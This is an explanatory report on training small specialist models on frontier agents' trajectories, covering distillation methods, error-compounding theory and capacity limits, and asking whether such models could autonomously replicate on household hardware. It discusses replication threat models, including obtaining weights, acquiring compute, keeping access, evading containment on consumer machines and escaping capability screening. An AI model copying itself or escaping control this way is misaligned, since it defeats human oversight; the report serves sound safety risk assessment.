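# Small specialist models trained on frontier agents' trajectories, and whether they could replicate autonomously

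## Background: agent trajectories, specialist models and autonomous replication

A language model is a program that predicts text. When connected to tools, such as one that runs commands on a computer, it can also carry out tasks. The most capable models, called frontier models, do this best, but they run on data-centre hardware. Each task they work through leaves a record, and developers can train a far smaller model to imitate the records of one kind of task. The small model may then do that kind of task well while remaining poor at most others.

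A long-standing worry in AI safety is that an AI system might copy itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. The models with the best computer skills have so far been too large to move easily, which would not be a problem for a small model with the same skills. It is mostly an open question whether training on a large model's trajectories could produce such a model.

### Agents and their trajectories

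The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Much of the research uses the terminal, a window for typed commands, because both the commands and the computer's replies are text. The program around the model is called the harness. According to *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the harness formats results for the model, offers it actions, manages how much history it sees and enforces limits on what it may do. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses, which makes some published comparisons hard to interpret.

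A trajectory, or trace, is the full record of one run: the task, whatever reasoning the model wrote out, each action and each result. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless example. The task was to install the web server nginx, set up its logging and a limit on request rates, and start it inside a container (a sealed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer). The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that had been given extra training on terminal tasks.

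The agent first tried to install nginx with administrator rights through a utility called sudo, but the command failed because sudo was not found. The agent wrote that a container might not have sudo, removed it from the command, and the installation succeeded. Some turns later, a check of the configuration file failed because a logging instruction was outside the block where it belonged. The agent moved the instruction, and when the next check failed because a section was missing, it added one. The usual command for starting a service also failed because the container had no service manager, so the agent launched nginx directly. The server then responded to a test request. The run took 15 turns and passed all eight automatic tests.

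Without the extra training, the same 8-billion-parameter model responded to the first error by trying to install sudo with sudo, which failed in the same way. It passed one of eight tests, and letting it write about eleven times as much text didn't improve that score.

Installing nginx takes one line, so most of what there is to learn from this record is in the four recoveries. Real installations can be much messier. In one run in *SW-$A^2$-Bench* (2026), an agent took six and a half minutes and 22 package operations to resolve a single missing dependency, and pulled in more than 150 packages.

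### Teachers, students and specialists

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or probabilities of a stronger one, the teacher. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, so that an agent can also inherit a teacher's scripts, notes or workflow, but it still requires the knowledge to persist in the student once the teacher is gone. In this report, distillation refers only to changes to the student model itself.

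The nginx agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training strengthens whatever worked. Shen and colleagues also ran a small distillation experiment with the same starting model, Qwen3-8B. The teacher was Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Qwen3-8B. They recorded 1,488 of Kimi-K2.5's trajectories, kept the 1,112 that earned full marks, and trained Qwen3-8B to predict the teacher's reasoning and actions.

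A student of this kind usually starts as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Google's Gemma 4 family, for example, is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and redistribution (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). The teacher can be a closed model, because its visible behaviour can be enough to train on, as Luo and colleagues point out.

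A specialist is a model trained to do well on a narrow set of tasks, whatever happens to its other abilities. *PIPer* (2025) describes a specialist in software set-up that is small enough to run on a user's own device. Its training combined distillation and reinforcement learning. At software set-up, it matched or outperformed GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B, though both are far behind today's frontier models. It also performed reasonably well on other terminal tasks, so a specialist can keep some ability outside its specialty.

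Even general-purpose small models are much better at some kinds of agent work than others. In *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the 12-billion-parameter model scores 77.6% on a simulated retail-service test and 18% on a set of hard terminal tasks. The 26-billion-parameter model scores higher on the retail test, at 85.5%, but lower on the terminal tasks, at 14%. A good score on one kind of agent work is therefore weak evidence of ability at another, and a larger model isn't necessarily better at both.

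### Why size matters

"Small" here means about 30 billion parameters or fewer. A parameter is a number that training sets, and running a model normally means holding all of them in memory. The arithmetic is short:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish parameters at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits, called quantization, cuts the memory needed to a quarter but loses some quality. A 9-billion-parameter model then needs 9 × 4 ÷ 8 = 4.5 gigabytes, a 26-billion-parameter model needs 13, and a trillion-parameter model like the teacher above would need 500.

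These figures are minimums. Practical 4-bit formats also store scaling factors beside the rounded numbers, and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists the 26-billion-parameter model at 16.2 gigabytes. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, which for an agent includes the trajectory so far. For Gemma that adds only 0.28 gigabytes at 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but Google designed the Gemma family to reduce this memory use, and other models may need more.

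"Mixture of experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token. Gemma's 26-billion-parameter model, for example, activates about 4 billion at a time. This reduces computation but saves little memory, because all 26 billion must still be loaded for the model to run at full speed, according to Google's documentation.

The table compares the two sizes with household devices. The memory figures for the television box and the phone are illustrative.

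| Device | Memory | 9 billion parameters (4.5 GB) | 26 billion parameters (13 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap television box | 2 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Phone | 8 GB, shared with the system and apps | Tight | Does not fit |
| Laptop | 16 GB, shared with the system and apps | Fits | Very tight |
| Common gaming graphics card | 8 GB | Fits | Does not fit |
| Better gaming graphics card | 16 GB | Fits easily | Borderline |

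Valve's monthly survey of machines used on Steam, its PC games shop, indicates how common the better graphics cards are. In November 2026, 35% of the machines had 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, 21% had 12, 17% had 16 and a little over 2% had 24, according to *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家. Some of these shares moved by eight or nine points in a single month, so they are rough, and people who play PC games own better hardware than most households. Still, a very large number of existing machines can hold a 9-billion-parameter model, though few graphics cards have comfortable room for one with 26 billion. Software can also run a model from ordinary memory on the main processor, which makes more machines usable but usually slows the agent down.

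Television boxes and phones need even smaller models, and it is easier to find one that fits than one that can do useful work there. Google built the two smallest Gemma 4 models for phones. The smaller of the two takes up about 0.8 gigabytes for text alone, but it solves 3% of the hard terminal tasks, compared with 36% for the 31-billion-parameter version.

### Autonomous replication

Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help, and that the copy can do the same. Published definitions differ in emphasis. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the system to reproduce its parameters, its application code and the software environment it runs in. *SOCK* (2025) requires a separate, running copy with equivalent function. Copying a file meets neither definition, since the copy has to run. The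 definition used here also requires the copy to be able to copy itself, because otherwise replication would stop after one generation.

The British government's AI Security Institute divides autonomous replication into obtaining the model's parameters, getting them running on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access afterwards. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, scores parts of this work separately. The institute states that a model that fails these parts probably can't replicate, but that passing all of them doesn't guarantee it can. Only an end-to-end test, which requires a model to complete every step in sequence, addresses that uncertainty.

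A model that fits on household hardware would change several of these parts at once. If it is open-weight, its parameters are already public, so it doesn't have to get them out of a company's protected servers as a closed frontier model would. A trillion-parameter model needs server hardware that somebody pays for and monitors, and a cloud company can close an account. Home computers have no common operator. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) makes the same point and predicts that containment will become much harder once replication reaches consumer machines. It uses a threshold of 40 billion parameters for a consumer graphics card, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and refers to the best such card on sale. At 4 bits each, 40 billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes, not counting working memory, which is more than the great majority of cards in the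 Steam survey can hold.

Evidence that AI systems in general can replicate has been thin and contradictory. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) found two studies that met its criteria, which reached opposite conclusions, and rated the evidence "speculative". It covered systems available up to mid-2025, which is old for this field. A newer, narrower study, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), asked models to write code that would let a language model replicate. Two open-weight models, of 27 and 31 billion parameters, succeeded. None of the smaller models that the researchers ran locally did, including those of up to 8 billion parameters that had ten attempts each. These were general-purpose models without special training for the task.

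### What "matching a frontier agent" could mean

The question is whether a model of about 30 billion parameters or fewer, trained on frontier agents' trajectories, could match frontier agents at the skills autonomous replication needs while staying weak at everything else. That weakness matters because anyone who screened models by their general ability would probably judge such a specialist harmless.

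"Match" is the slippery word. The usual sense is equal success on average. Luo and colleagues define an agent's competence as its expected score over a range of tasks,

$$\text{competence} = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim P}\,[\,u(q, \tau)\,],$$

where $q$ is a task drawn from the range $P$, $\tau$ is the trajectory the agent produces, and $u$ scores the result. In practice, researchers run the agent on a fixed list of tasks and report the share it completes. Two agents can tie on this measure while failing at different things for different reasons.

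A harder standard is equal reliability over a long chain of steps. Suppose a task has fifty steps and any error makes the run fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 60% of its runs ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.60$), while one at 95% per step finishes about 8%. A four-point gap on single steps, which is easy to overlook in a table of results, therefore becomes a much larger gap over the whole task. Reliability also depends on how often an agent repairs its mistakes, so this calculation underestimates agents that can recover. In the nginx run, the agent made four errors and still completed the task.

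Some common scores don't show this kind of reliability. The AI Security Institute reports pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. An agent with a 7% chance of success per attempt has a pass@10 of about 52%. Shen and colleagues scored their distilled student by the best of 16 attempts. Such scores are reasonable if failures have no consequences, since an agent can just try again, but they overstate the agent's ability when a failed attempt breaks the machine or alerts its owner.

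Finally, matching can mean equal success in unfamiliar conditions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking terminal tasks that an agent could already solve and altering the computer they ran on, for example by making a folder read-only. The goal was the same and the task could still be solved, but the old approach no longer worked. All seven models did worse. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5 fell from 93.2% to 71.7%. On another, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 started almost level, at 94.5% and 92.7%, but scored 61.9% and 74.7% after the changes, a gap of nearly 13 points.

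How an agent handles unfamiliar situations matters a great deal for replication, because strangers' computers are rarely set up alike. Evidence on this is also harder to find. Bin and colleagues report that tests of terminal agents mostly score final outcomes and give uneven coverage of how agents recover from problems. Studies of small distilled agents most often report average success on a fixed list of tasks, which is the easiest of the three kinds of match to achieve.

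## How training on trajectories works, and what theory says about its limits

The simplest way to train a small model on an agent's trajectories takes the same four steps for any task. Developers first run the teacher on many tasks and save the records. They then keep the successful runs, which they usually identify with automatic tests like the eight in the nginx example. Next, they mark which parts of each record the student should learn to write. Finally, they fine-tune the student, which means they train an existing model further to predict those parts one token at a time.

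### Imitating recorded runs

The marking matters because a trajectory mixes the teacher's reasoning and commands with the computer's output. A student gains little from learning to predict that output, since a real computer will supply it later. Developers therefore exclude the output from the loss, the number that training reduces. The student still receives the output as input, including error messages, but training scores it only on how well it predicts the teacher's response.

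Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the loss as a sum over the teacher's tokens. For one trajectory it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{m_t} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t,j} \mid h_t,\, a_{t,<j}\right)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, which training adjusts.
- $T$ is the number of turns in the run.
- $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token of what the teacher wrote at turn $t$, and $m_t$ is the number of tokens it wrote there.
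- $h_t$ is the history before turn $t$: the task, the earlier actions and the computer's replies.
- $a_{t,<j}$ is the part of the current action that comes before token $j$.
- $\pi_\theta(\ldots)$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's token.

Tool results appear only in $h_t$, so the student reads them but is not trained to predict them. A token that the student gives a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Most of the loss therefore comes from places where the student would have done something different from the teacher.

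Luo and colleagues point out that keeping only clean, successful runs can leave the training data without examples of diagnosis and recovery like those in the nginx run. Some developers deliberately keep a failed decision together with its correction, or give some decisions more weight in the loss than others.

Filtering can also give the student better examples than plain imitation does. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that a student which imitates its teacher perfectly ends up with exactly the teacher's error. If a test has removed the teacher's failed runs, the student is copying something better than the teacher's average. How much better depends on the test, since a weak one lets bad runs through.

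Training on trajectories requires only the teacher's text, but if a company hides its model's reasoning, the student must learn from the actions alone.

### Practising with a teacher or a test

In on-policy distillation, the student does the task itself and the teacher scores what it writes. A common score is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At one point in a run it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid h)}$$

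where $v$ runs over every token that could come next and $h$ is the history of the student's own run. For each token, the fraction compares the student's probability with the teacher's. The sum then averages the logarithm of that fraction, counting most heavily the tokens the student is likely to write. The result is zero when the two models agree, and large when the student favours something the teacher would almost never do.

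Reverse KL weights the mismatch between student and teacher by the student's probabilities, while forward KL weights it by the teacher's. Suppose two commands would work equally well, and the teacher picks each half the time while the student always picks the first. The reverse divergence is only 0.69, but the forward divergence is infinite because the student never picks the second command. A small student trained with reverse KL can therefore learn one workable approach without learning every alternative.

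Li and colleagues note that the standard form of this method needs the teacher's probabilities, which closed models such as GPT and Gemini don't supply. It also works poorly at first when the student is weak, because early runs go wrong within a few turns and the teacher then scores situations the student can't recover from.

An agent's mistake may also look fine until much later. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) therefore looks for the mistake only after the run is over. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student starts a run and a stronger model takes over at a random turn and finishes it, so that an ordinary test can check the outcome. Luo and colleagues observe that a teacher's token-by-token feedback may become less reliable as tool errors pile up. *SOD* (2026) reduces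 the weight of that feedback when student and teacher drift further apart from one step to the next.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs no teacher at all. The model attempts the same task several times, a test marks each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. In its simplest form, training increases

$$\sum_{t} A \,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t), \qquad A = \text{reward of this attempt} - \text{average reward of the group}.$$

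If every attempt fails, $A$ is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing. A small model with a 2% chance of success on a long task will fail eight attempts out of eight about 85% of the time. This is one reason to begin with a teacher's trajectories and use reinforcement learning later.

| Method | Who acts during training | Feedback | Closed teacher possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on trajectories | Teacher | Every token the teacher wrote | Yes |
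| On-policy distillation, standard form | Student | The teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens | No |
| Mixed runs (Li and colleagues) | Both, with the teacher's share shrinking | The teacher's action at every turn | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Student | One score per run | No teacher needed |

Li and colleagues compared all four on software repair, using student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on trajectories at least doubled the students' scores, mixed runs did best, and reinforcement learning barely helped. The comparison slightly disadvantaged reinforcement learning, which had 293 training tasks while the others drew on 2,338.

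### Domain experts, and merging them

The large laboratories now routinely train specialists, though mostly as an intermediate product. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview by Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, explains that they do this because earlier skills tend to fade when developers use reinforcement learning to teach one model mathematics, then code, then agent tasks.

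DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra avoid this by training several copies of a base model, each in a single domain, and then merging these experts by on-policy distillation. A student of the same size works through tasks from all the domains, and the relevant expert acts as its teacher, scoring each token the student writes. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses more than ten teachers. GLM-5 applies the same technique across training stages, with an earlier version of the model as the teacher, to restore abilities that later training has weakened.

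The teachers here are usually no larger than the student, so they contribute specialisation. This supports one part of the small-specialist idea, since a model of a given size evidently gets better at a domain by concentrating on it than by training on everything in turn. But merging also works, at least well enough for several laboratories to depend on it, so a model can apparently hold several specialisms at once, and strength in one domain doesn't require weakness elsewhere. These models are also very large, and whether 9 billion parameters have room for even one specialism at a frontier level is a separate question.

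### Knowledge outside the model

Parameters aren't the only place to put what a teacher knows. Luo and colleagues sort agent distillation by where the knowledge ends up:

- In the model, as changed parameters. This includes learning from a teacher's written answers, from recorded trajectories, and from feedback on the student's own text or its own runs as an agent.
- In artifacts, which are files the agent can consult or execute, such as notes on past failures, checklists, worked examples and scripts.
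- In the harness, as rules that control a run. A rule might require a full set of tests after every edit and undo the edit if any of them fails.

One method in the survey organises a teacher model's successful runs into a memory for a smaller student model, whose parameters never change. In another, the teacher writes tools that the student only needs to call.

Nearly all the limits discussed below concern the model, but an agent can also look up facts that its model doesn't contain. Instructions and scripts take up very little space compared with several gigabytes of parameters. A small model with good files may therefore do better than its size suggests, though it still has to pick the right file at the right moment and cope when the instructions don't fit the machine.

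### How errors compound

A student that has only read a teacher's runs has only seen situations the teacher got into. Its first mistake may put it in a situation that appears nowhere in the training data, where a second mistake is more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps:

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

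$J$ is the expected total cost of a run, where each of the $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1. $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the student departs from the teacher's choice, measured in situations the teacher reached. $T$ is squared because the student could first go wrong at any of the $T$ steps, each with a chance of about $\varepsilon$, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too, adding up to $T$ to the total cost. With 50 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound allows an expected loss of 25 steps, compared with half a step if errors didn't spread.

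The bound describes a worst case. Problems exist in which the loss really does grow this way, but many tasks are more forgiving, and a follow-up paper made it clear what the forgiveness consists of. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a procedure called DAgger. The student acts, the teacher labels every situation the student reached with the action it would have taken, and the student trains on the growing collection. The bound becomes linear:

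$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the student's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss over the rest of the run if the teacher takes over right after it. If the teacher can always get back on track within two steps, $u$ is about 2, and the loss over 50 steps at a 1% error rate is at most one step. If some mistakes cannot be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with $T^2$.

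Agents make both kinds of mistake when they work on computers. The failed sudo command in the nginx run changed nothing, so its $u$ was tiny. An agent that deletes a file it needs, or cuts its own network connection, may be unable to recover. On-policy distillation, which corrects the student on its own runs, helps a great deal with recoverable mistakes but little with irreversible ones.

For years the usual lesson from these two bounds was that copying recorded runs is inherently worse than practising under supervision. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this isn't so in general. The older analysis counted wrong actions one at a time. Foster and colleagues analysed the logarithmic loss, which is what fine-tuning on trajectories actually uses, and found that a student trained on $n$ recorded runs falls short of the teacher's expected reward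 by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of different behaviours the student could in principle learn, and $\delta$ is a small probability that the bound fails. The bound does not depend on the number of steps. If only success counts, $R$ is 1, and a long task needs no more recorded runs than a short one. This is because the logarithmic loss adds up over the whole run, so a student can have a low loss only if it rarely departs from the teacher anywhere in the run. Under the same conditions, letting the student practise under the teacher's supervision brings no general improvement. When Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, students did no worse on longer runs.

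The result assumes that the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation. Language models usually choose partly at random, which weakens the guarantee, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many runs instead of twice as many. A more serious assumption is that the student can represent the teacher's behaviour exactly.

A small student of a frontier model may well fail that condition. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as a case where the condition can fail, and shows that errors then compound again. Even if some version of the student would closely match the teacher, ordinary training can produce one whose mismatch is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the run. Every method that adds up a loss token by token or step by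 step has this worst case, including those in which the student practises. Other methods avoid it in theory but need impractical amounts of computation.

Much therefore depends on whether the student can represent the teacher, and being a specialist could help. A 9-billion-parameter model can't reproduce everything a trillion-parameter model does, but it might reproduce what the larger model does when it installs a web server. If the student's whole job is installing web servers, the guarantee requires only that. The theory doesn't establish which tasks are narrow enough.

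Measurements suggest that real students are somewhere in between. Li and colleagues let a 4-billion-parameter student act on its own and measured its reverse KL divergence from a 30-billion-parameter teacher. With fine-tuning on recorded runs, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With mixed runs, it stayed near 0.10. Compounding was visible but modest, though the gap between these two models was far smaller than the gap between a small student and a frontier agent.

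### From reliable steps to reliable runs

If errors are independent and any error makes a run fail, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right succeeds on about 60% of 50-step runs. An agent that gets 97% right succeeds on about 22%. It would need to get about 99.8% of its steps right to succeed on 90% of runs.

Repairs and repeated attempts both help a weaker agent. An agent that errs on 3% of its steps but repairs two thirds of those errors makes a fatal error on 1% of steps, so it finishes as many runs as an agent that errs on 1% and repairs nothing. An agent with a 22% chance of success fails all of five independent attempts with probability $0.78^5 \approx 0.29$, so it succeeds at least once about 71% of the time. A small agent that is cheap to run could therefore make up for much of its unreliability by trying repeatedly.

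The conclusion in that last sentence depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. A success rate of 22% could mean that the agent has a 22% chance at every task, or that it always succeeds on 22% of tasks and never on the rest. In the second case, five attempts achieve no more than one. The untrained model in the nginx example looks like the second case, since letting it write far more text did not raise its score. Real agents fall between these extremes, and finding out where requires repeated runs on the same task.

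Steps within a run aren't independent either. In the runs that Li and colleagues examined, the 4-billion-parameter model before training failed to submit any solution almost half the time. An AI judge put 16% of those failures down to repetitive loops, in which each wrong step leads to another of the same kind. (After training with a teacher, the shares for loops were higher, but so few runs then ended without a submission that the percentages mean little.)

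This kind of clustering can make the simple formula too pessimistic. An agent that errs on 3% of its steps makes an average of 1.5 errors per 50-step run. If all the errors came in 20-step loops, 7.5% of runs would contain a loop and the other 92.5% would have no errors.

Steps also differ in difficulty. An agent that always succeeds at 49 of 50 steps but succeeds at the remaining one only 22% of the time has an average step reliability of 98.4%, and it finishes 22% of its runs. More practice on the 49 easy steps wouldn't help it finish more runs, while better training on the hard one could help a lot. An average over steps can't distinguish this agent from one that is slightly unreliable at every step, which is a good reason to trust tests of whole runs over scores for single steps.

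### How much a small model can hold

Researchers have measured how many facts fit into a model by training models on made-up data and checking what they retain. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits.

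At 2 bits per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model can hold 18 billion bits, while a trillion-parameter teacher can hold 2 trillion. The smaller capacity is still large, since *Physics of Language Models* estimates that English Wikipedia and textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits. The 2-bit figure was still correct when each parameter was rounded to 8 bits, but it may not apply to the 4-bit versions that fit on household hardware.

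Better training methods don't seem to raise this ceiling. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026, a different Li from the one above) tested open-weight models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Among models of the same size, release date made no detectable difference.

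Earlier work reports that the model size needed for a given score on standard tests of reasoning and instruction following has been halving about every three and a half months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* accepts this trend for skills but rejects it for facts. The difference makes sense, because a skill can be improved by finding a more compact method, which isn't possible for an arbitrary fact such as a date.

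This is encouraging for small specialists to the extent that their work is procedural, such as reading an error message and deciding what to check next. Their work also requires facts, such as which package supplies a missing library, though the agent can often look these up.

A limit also shows up in the general quality of a model's predictions. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, start from a standard formula for a model trained in the ordinary way,

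$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on new text, $N$ is its number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens it trained on. $E$ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to experiments. As $D$ grows, the term with $B$ shrinks to nothing, but the term with $A$ stays. A small model therefore has a floor that more data can't lower.

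Busbridge and colleagues studied distillation by training student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation often got a student to a given loss with less data or computation, but it did not get the student below the loss that ordinary training would reach with enough of both. The experiments used general English web text, however, and a small model that needs to be good at only one kind of task may be able to get much closer to its teacher's level.

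### When the teacher is too strong

In the same experiments, improving the teacher helped the student only up to a point, after which better teachers produced worse students. Others have since found the same effect in reasoning tasks, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the small model learnability gap. A frontier model's long chains of reasoning can be too difficult for a small student to learn from, so the student learns more from a weaker teacher's shorter reasoning. According to *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), the gap is usually narrower for students that already specialise in mathematics and wider for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. A student that already knows the domain seems better able to use an expert's explanations.

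The mismatch needn't be large. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter student failed to learn from the strongest of four teachers, although that teacher had only 4 billion parameters. The student's learning depended on whether the teacher's scores separated its correct attempts from its incorrect ones. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), a student of the same size had two teachers and learned more from the one with lower benchmark scores, whose word-by-word choices were closer to the student's own.

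*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) provides good evidence on the other side. It compared teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters and concluded that when one teacher is much better than the other, its advantages outweigh any capacity gap. On tasks where distillation achieved little, neither teacher was reliably better.

Frontier agents are much better than mid-sized ones at long computer tasks, so this finding favours learning from the frontier. The learnability gap then looks more like a reason to choose and shorten trajectories carefully than a barrier. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives this reading some theoretical support. It proves, for a simple problem with two possible answers, that a low-capacity student learns only the part of the teacher's knowledge it can represent, and that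 useful training data has to fall within that part. Almost all of these experiments used reasoning problems, though, and a long run on a real computer may demand more of a small student.

### Whether a narrow skill comes apart from general ones

The idea of a specialist model assumes that a model can have a narrow skill without broader skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this by training small networks on an artificial task, which was to determine whether the number of ones among certain bits was odd or even. Four easy subtasks used 4 bits each, and a hard task combined all 16.

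Of 40 networks trained on the easy subtasks together with the hard one, 27 learned the hard task. None of the 40 trained on the hard task alone learned it, even after 2 billion examples. Evidently, learning the easy subtasks helped the networks learn the hard one. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and note that some real skills, such as driving, don't need broad training on text. Still, the result suggests that learning a narrow skill can require broad training.

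This is hardly an obstacle for a specialist made by fine-tuning, because someone else has already paid for the broad pretraining of the open-weight model it starts from. It would be a serious obstacle to training a small agent from scratch on trajectories alone.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to reduce existing networks to a single skill by pruning, which means deleting parts of a network and briefly retraining the rest. In the artificial task, networks pruned to keep one skill could often recover part of another that the pruning was supposed to remove, though results varied between networks. Adding a training penalty that pushed each network to use fewer of its parts separated the skills much more cleanly.

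They then pruned a 1-billion-parameter language model to keep only its ability to predict Python code. After retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the model apparently had no separate Python region to preserve. Pruning also needed less data than distilling a larger model into a student trained from scratch, which is another reason to start from an existing model.

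They did not test what the pruned language models could still do outside Python, which is needed to judge whether a specialist that looks harmless really is. Training on one kind of trajectory isn't meant to remove other abilities, but some fade anyway. Hugging Face, for example, describes a technique for restoring behaviour that fine-tuning on a new domain has erased. How much fades probably depends on the training, so a specialist's weakness at other tasks has to be measured in each case.

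Michaud and colleagues end with two possible explanations of general ability. It may be a large collection of separate mechanisms, each suited to particular tasks, in which case it should be possible to move the relevant ones into a much smaller model. Or it may come mostly from a single method used in every task, in which case it would be hard to make a small, narrow system as strong as a general one. Their experiments don't show which is right.

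## Experiments on short tool-use tasks

Most controlled experiments on distilled agents use short tasks, such as a few searches, a calculation or a conversation with a customer. These are far easier than setting up software on an unfamiliar computer, and mistakes do no lasting damage. But researchers can test a student and its teacher on the same set of hundreds of questions, which makes the gap between them fairly easy to measure.

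### Search and calculation

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*. The teacher was Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and the students had 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. All of them could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and run short Python programs, with at most five steps per question. The teacher attempted 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining two facts, and 2,000 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Kang and colleagues kept only the trajectories that reached the right answer, about 2,000 in total.

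They then tested the students on eight sets of factual and mathematical questions. For comparison, they trained other copies of the same models on the teacher's written reasoning alone, without tools. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | Trained on reasoning text | Agent before training | Agent after training | With two added devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 13.6 | 1.8 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
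| 1.5 billion | 21.2 | 7.9 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| 3 billion | 27.7 | 21.2 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| 7 billion | 33.5 | 36.5 | 39.9 | 42.6 |
| Teacher, 32 billion | – | 46.0 | – | – |

Kang and colleagues emphasise that, with the added devices, each distilled agent roughly matches or beats the next size up trained on reasoning text. The comparison favours the agents, because they have tools and the other models don't. When they gave the reasoning models retrieved documents, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose to 24.6, overtaking the smallest agent's. The two larger agents kept their lead over the reasoning models one size up.

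The "before" column also overstates the improvement, because untrained small models often wrote tool calls that didn't run. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 7.9 as an agent but 20.3 when it reasoned only in text, so much of its rise to 30.5 came from learning to write tool calls that worked.

One of the two devices, the first-thought prefix, improves the teacher's trajectories. As an agent, the teacher tended to start calculating at once, and it solved 58% of the harder training problems in mathematics, compared with 71% when it reasoned in text. Kang and colleagues had it write the first step of an ordinary text solution and then continue as an agent from there, which raised its score to 67%. The students' average scores improved by 0.7 to 2.4 points, but the students also searched less. On a question that involved the founder of geometry, one student wrote "Euclid"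 from memory instead of looking it up.

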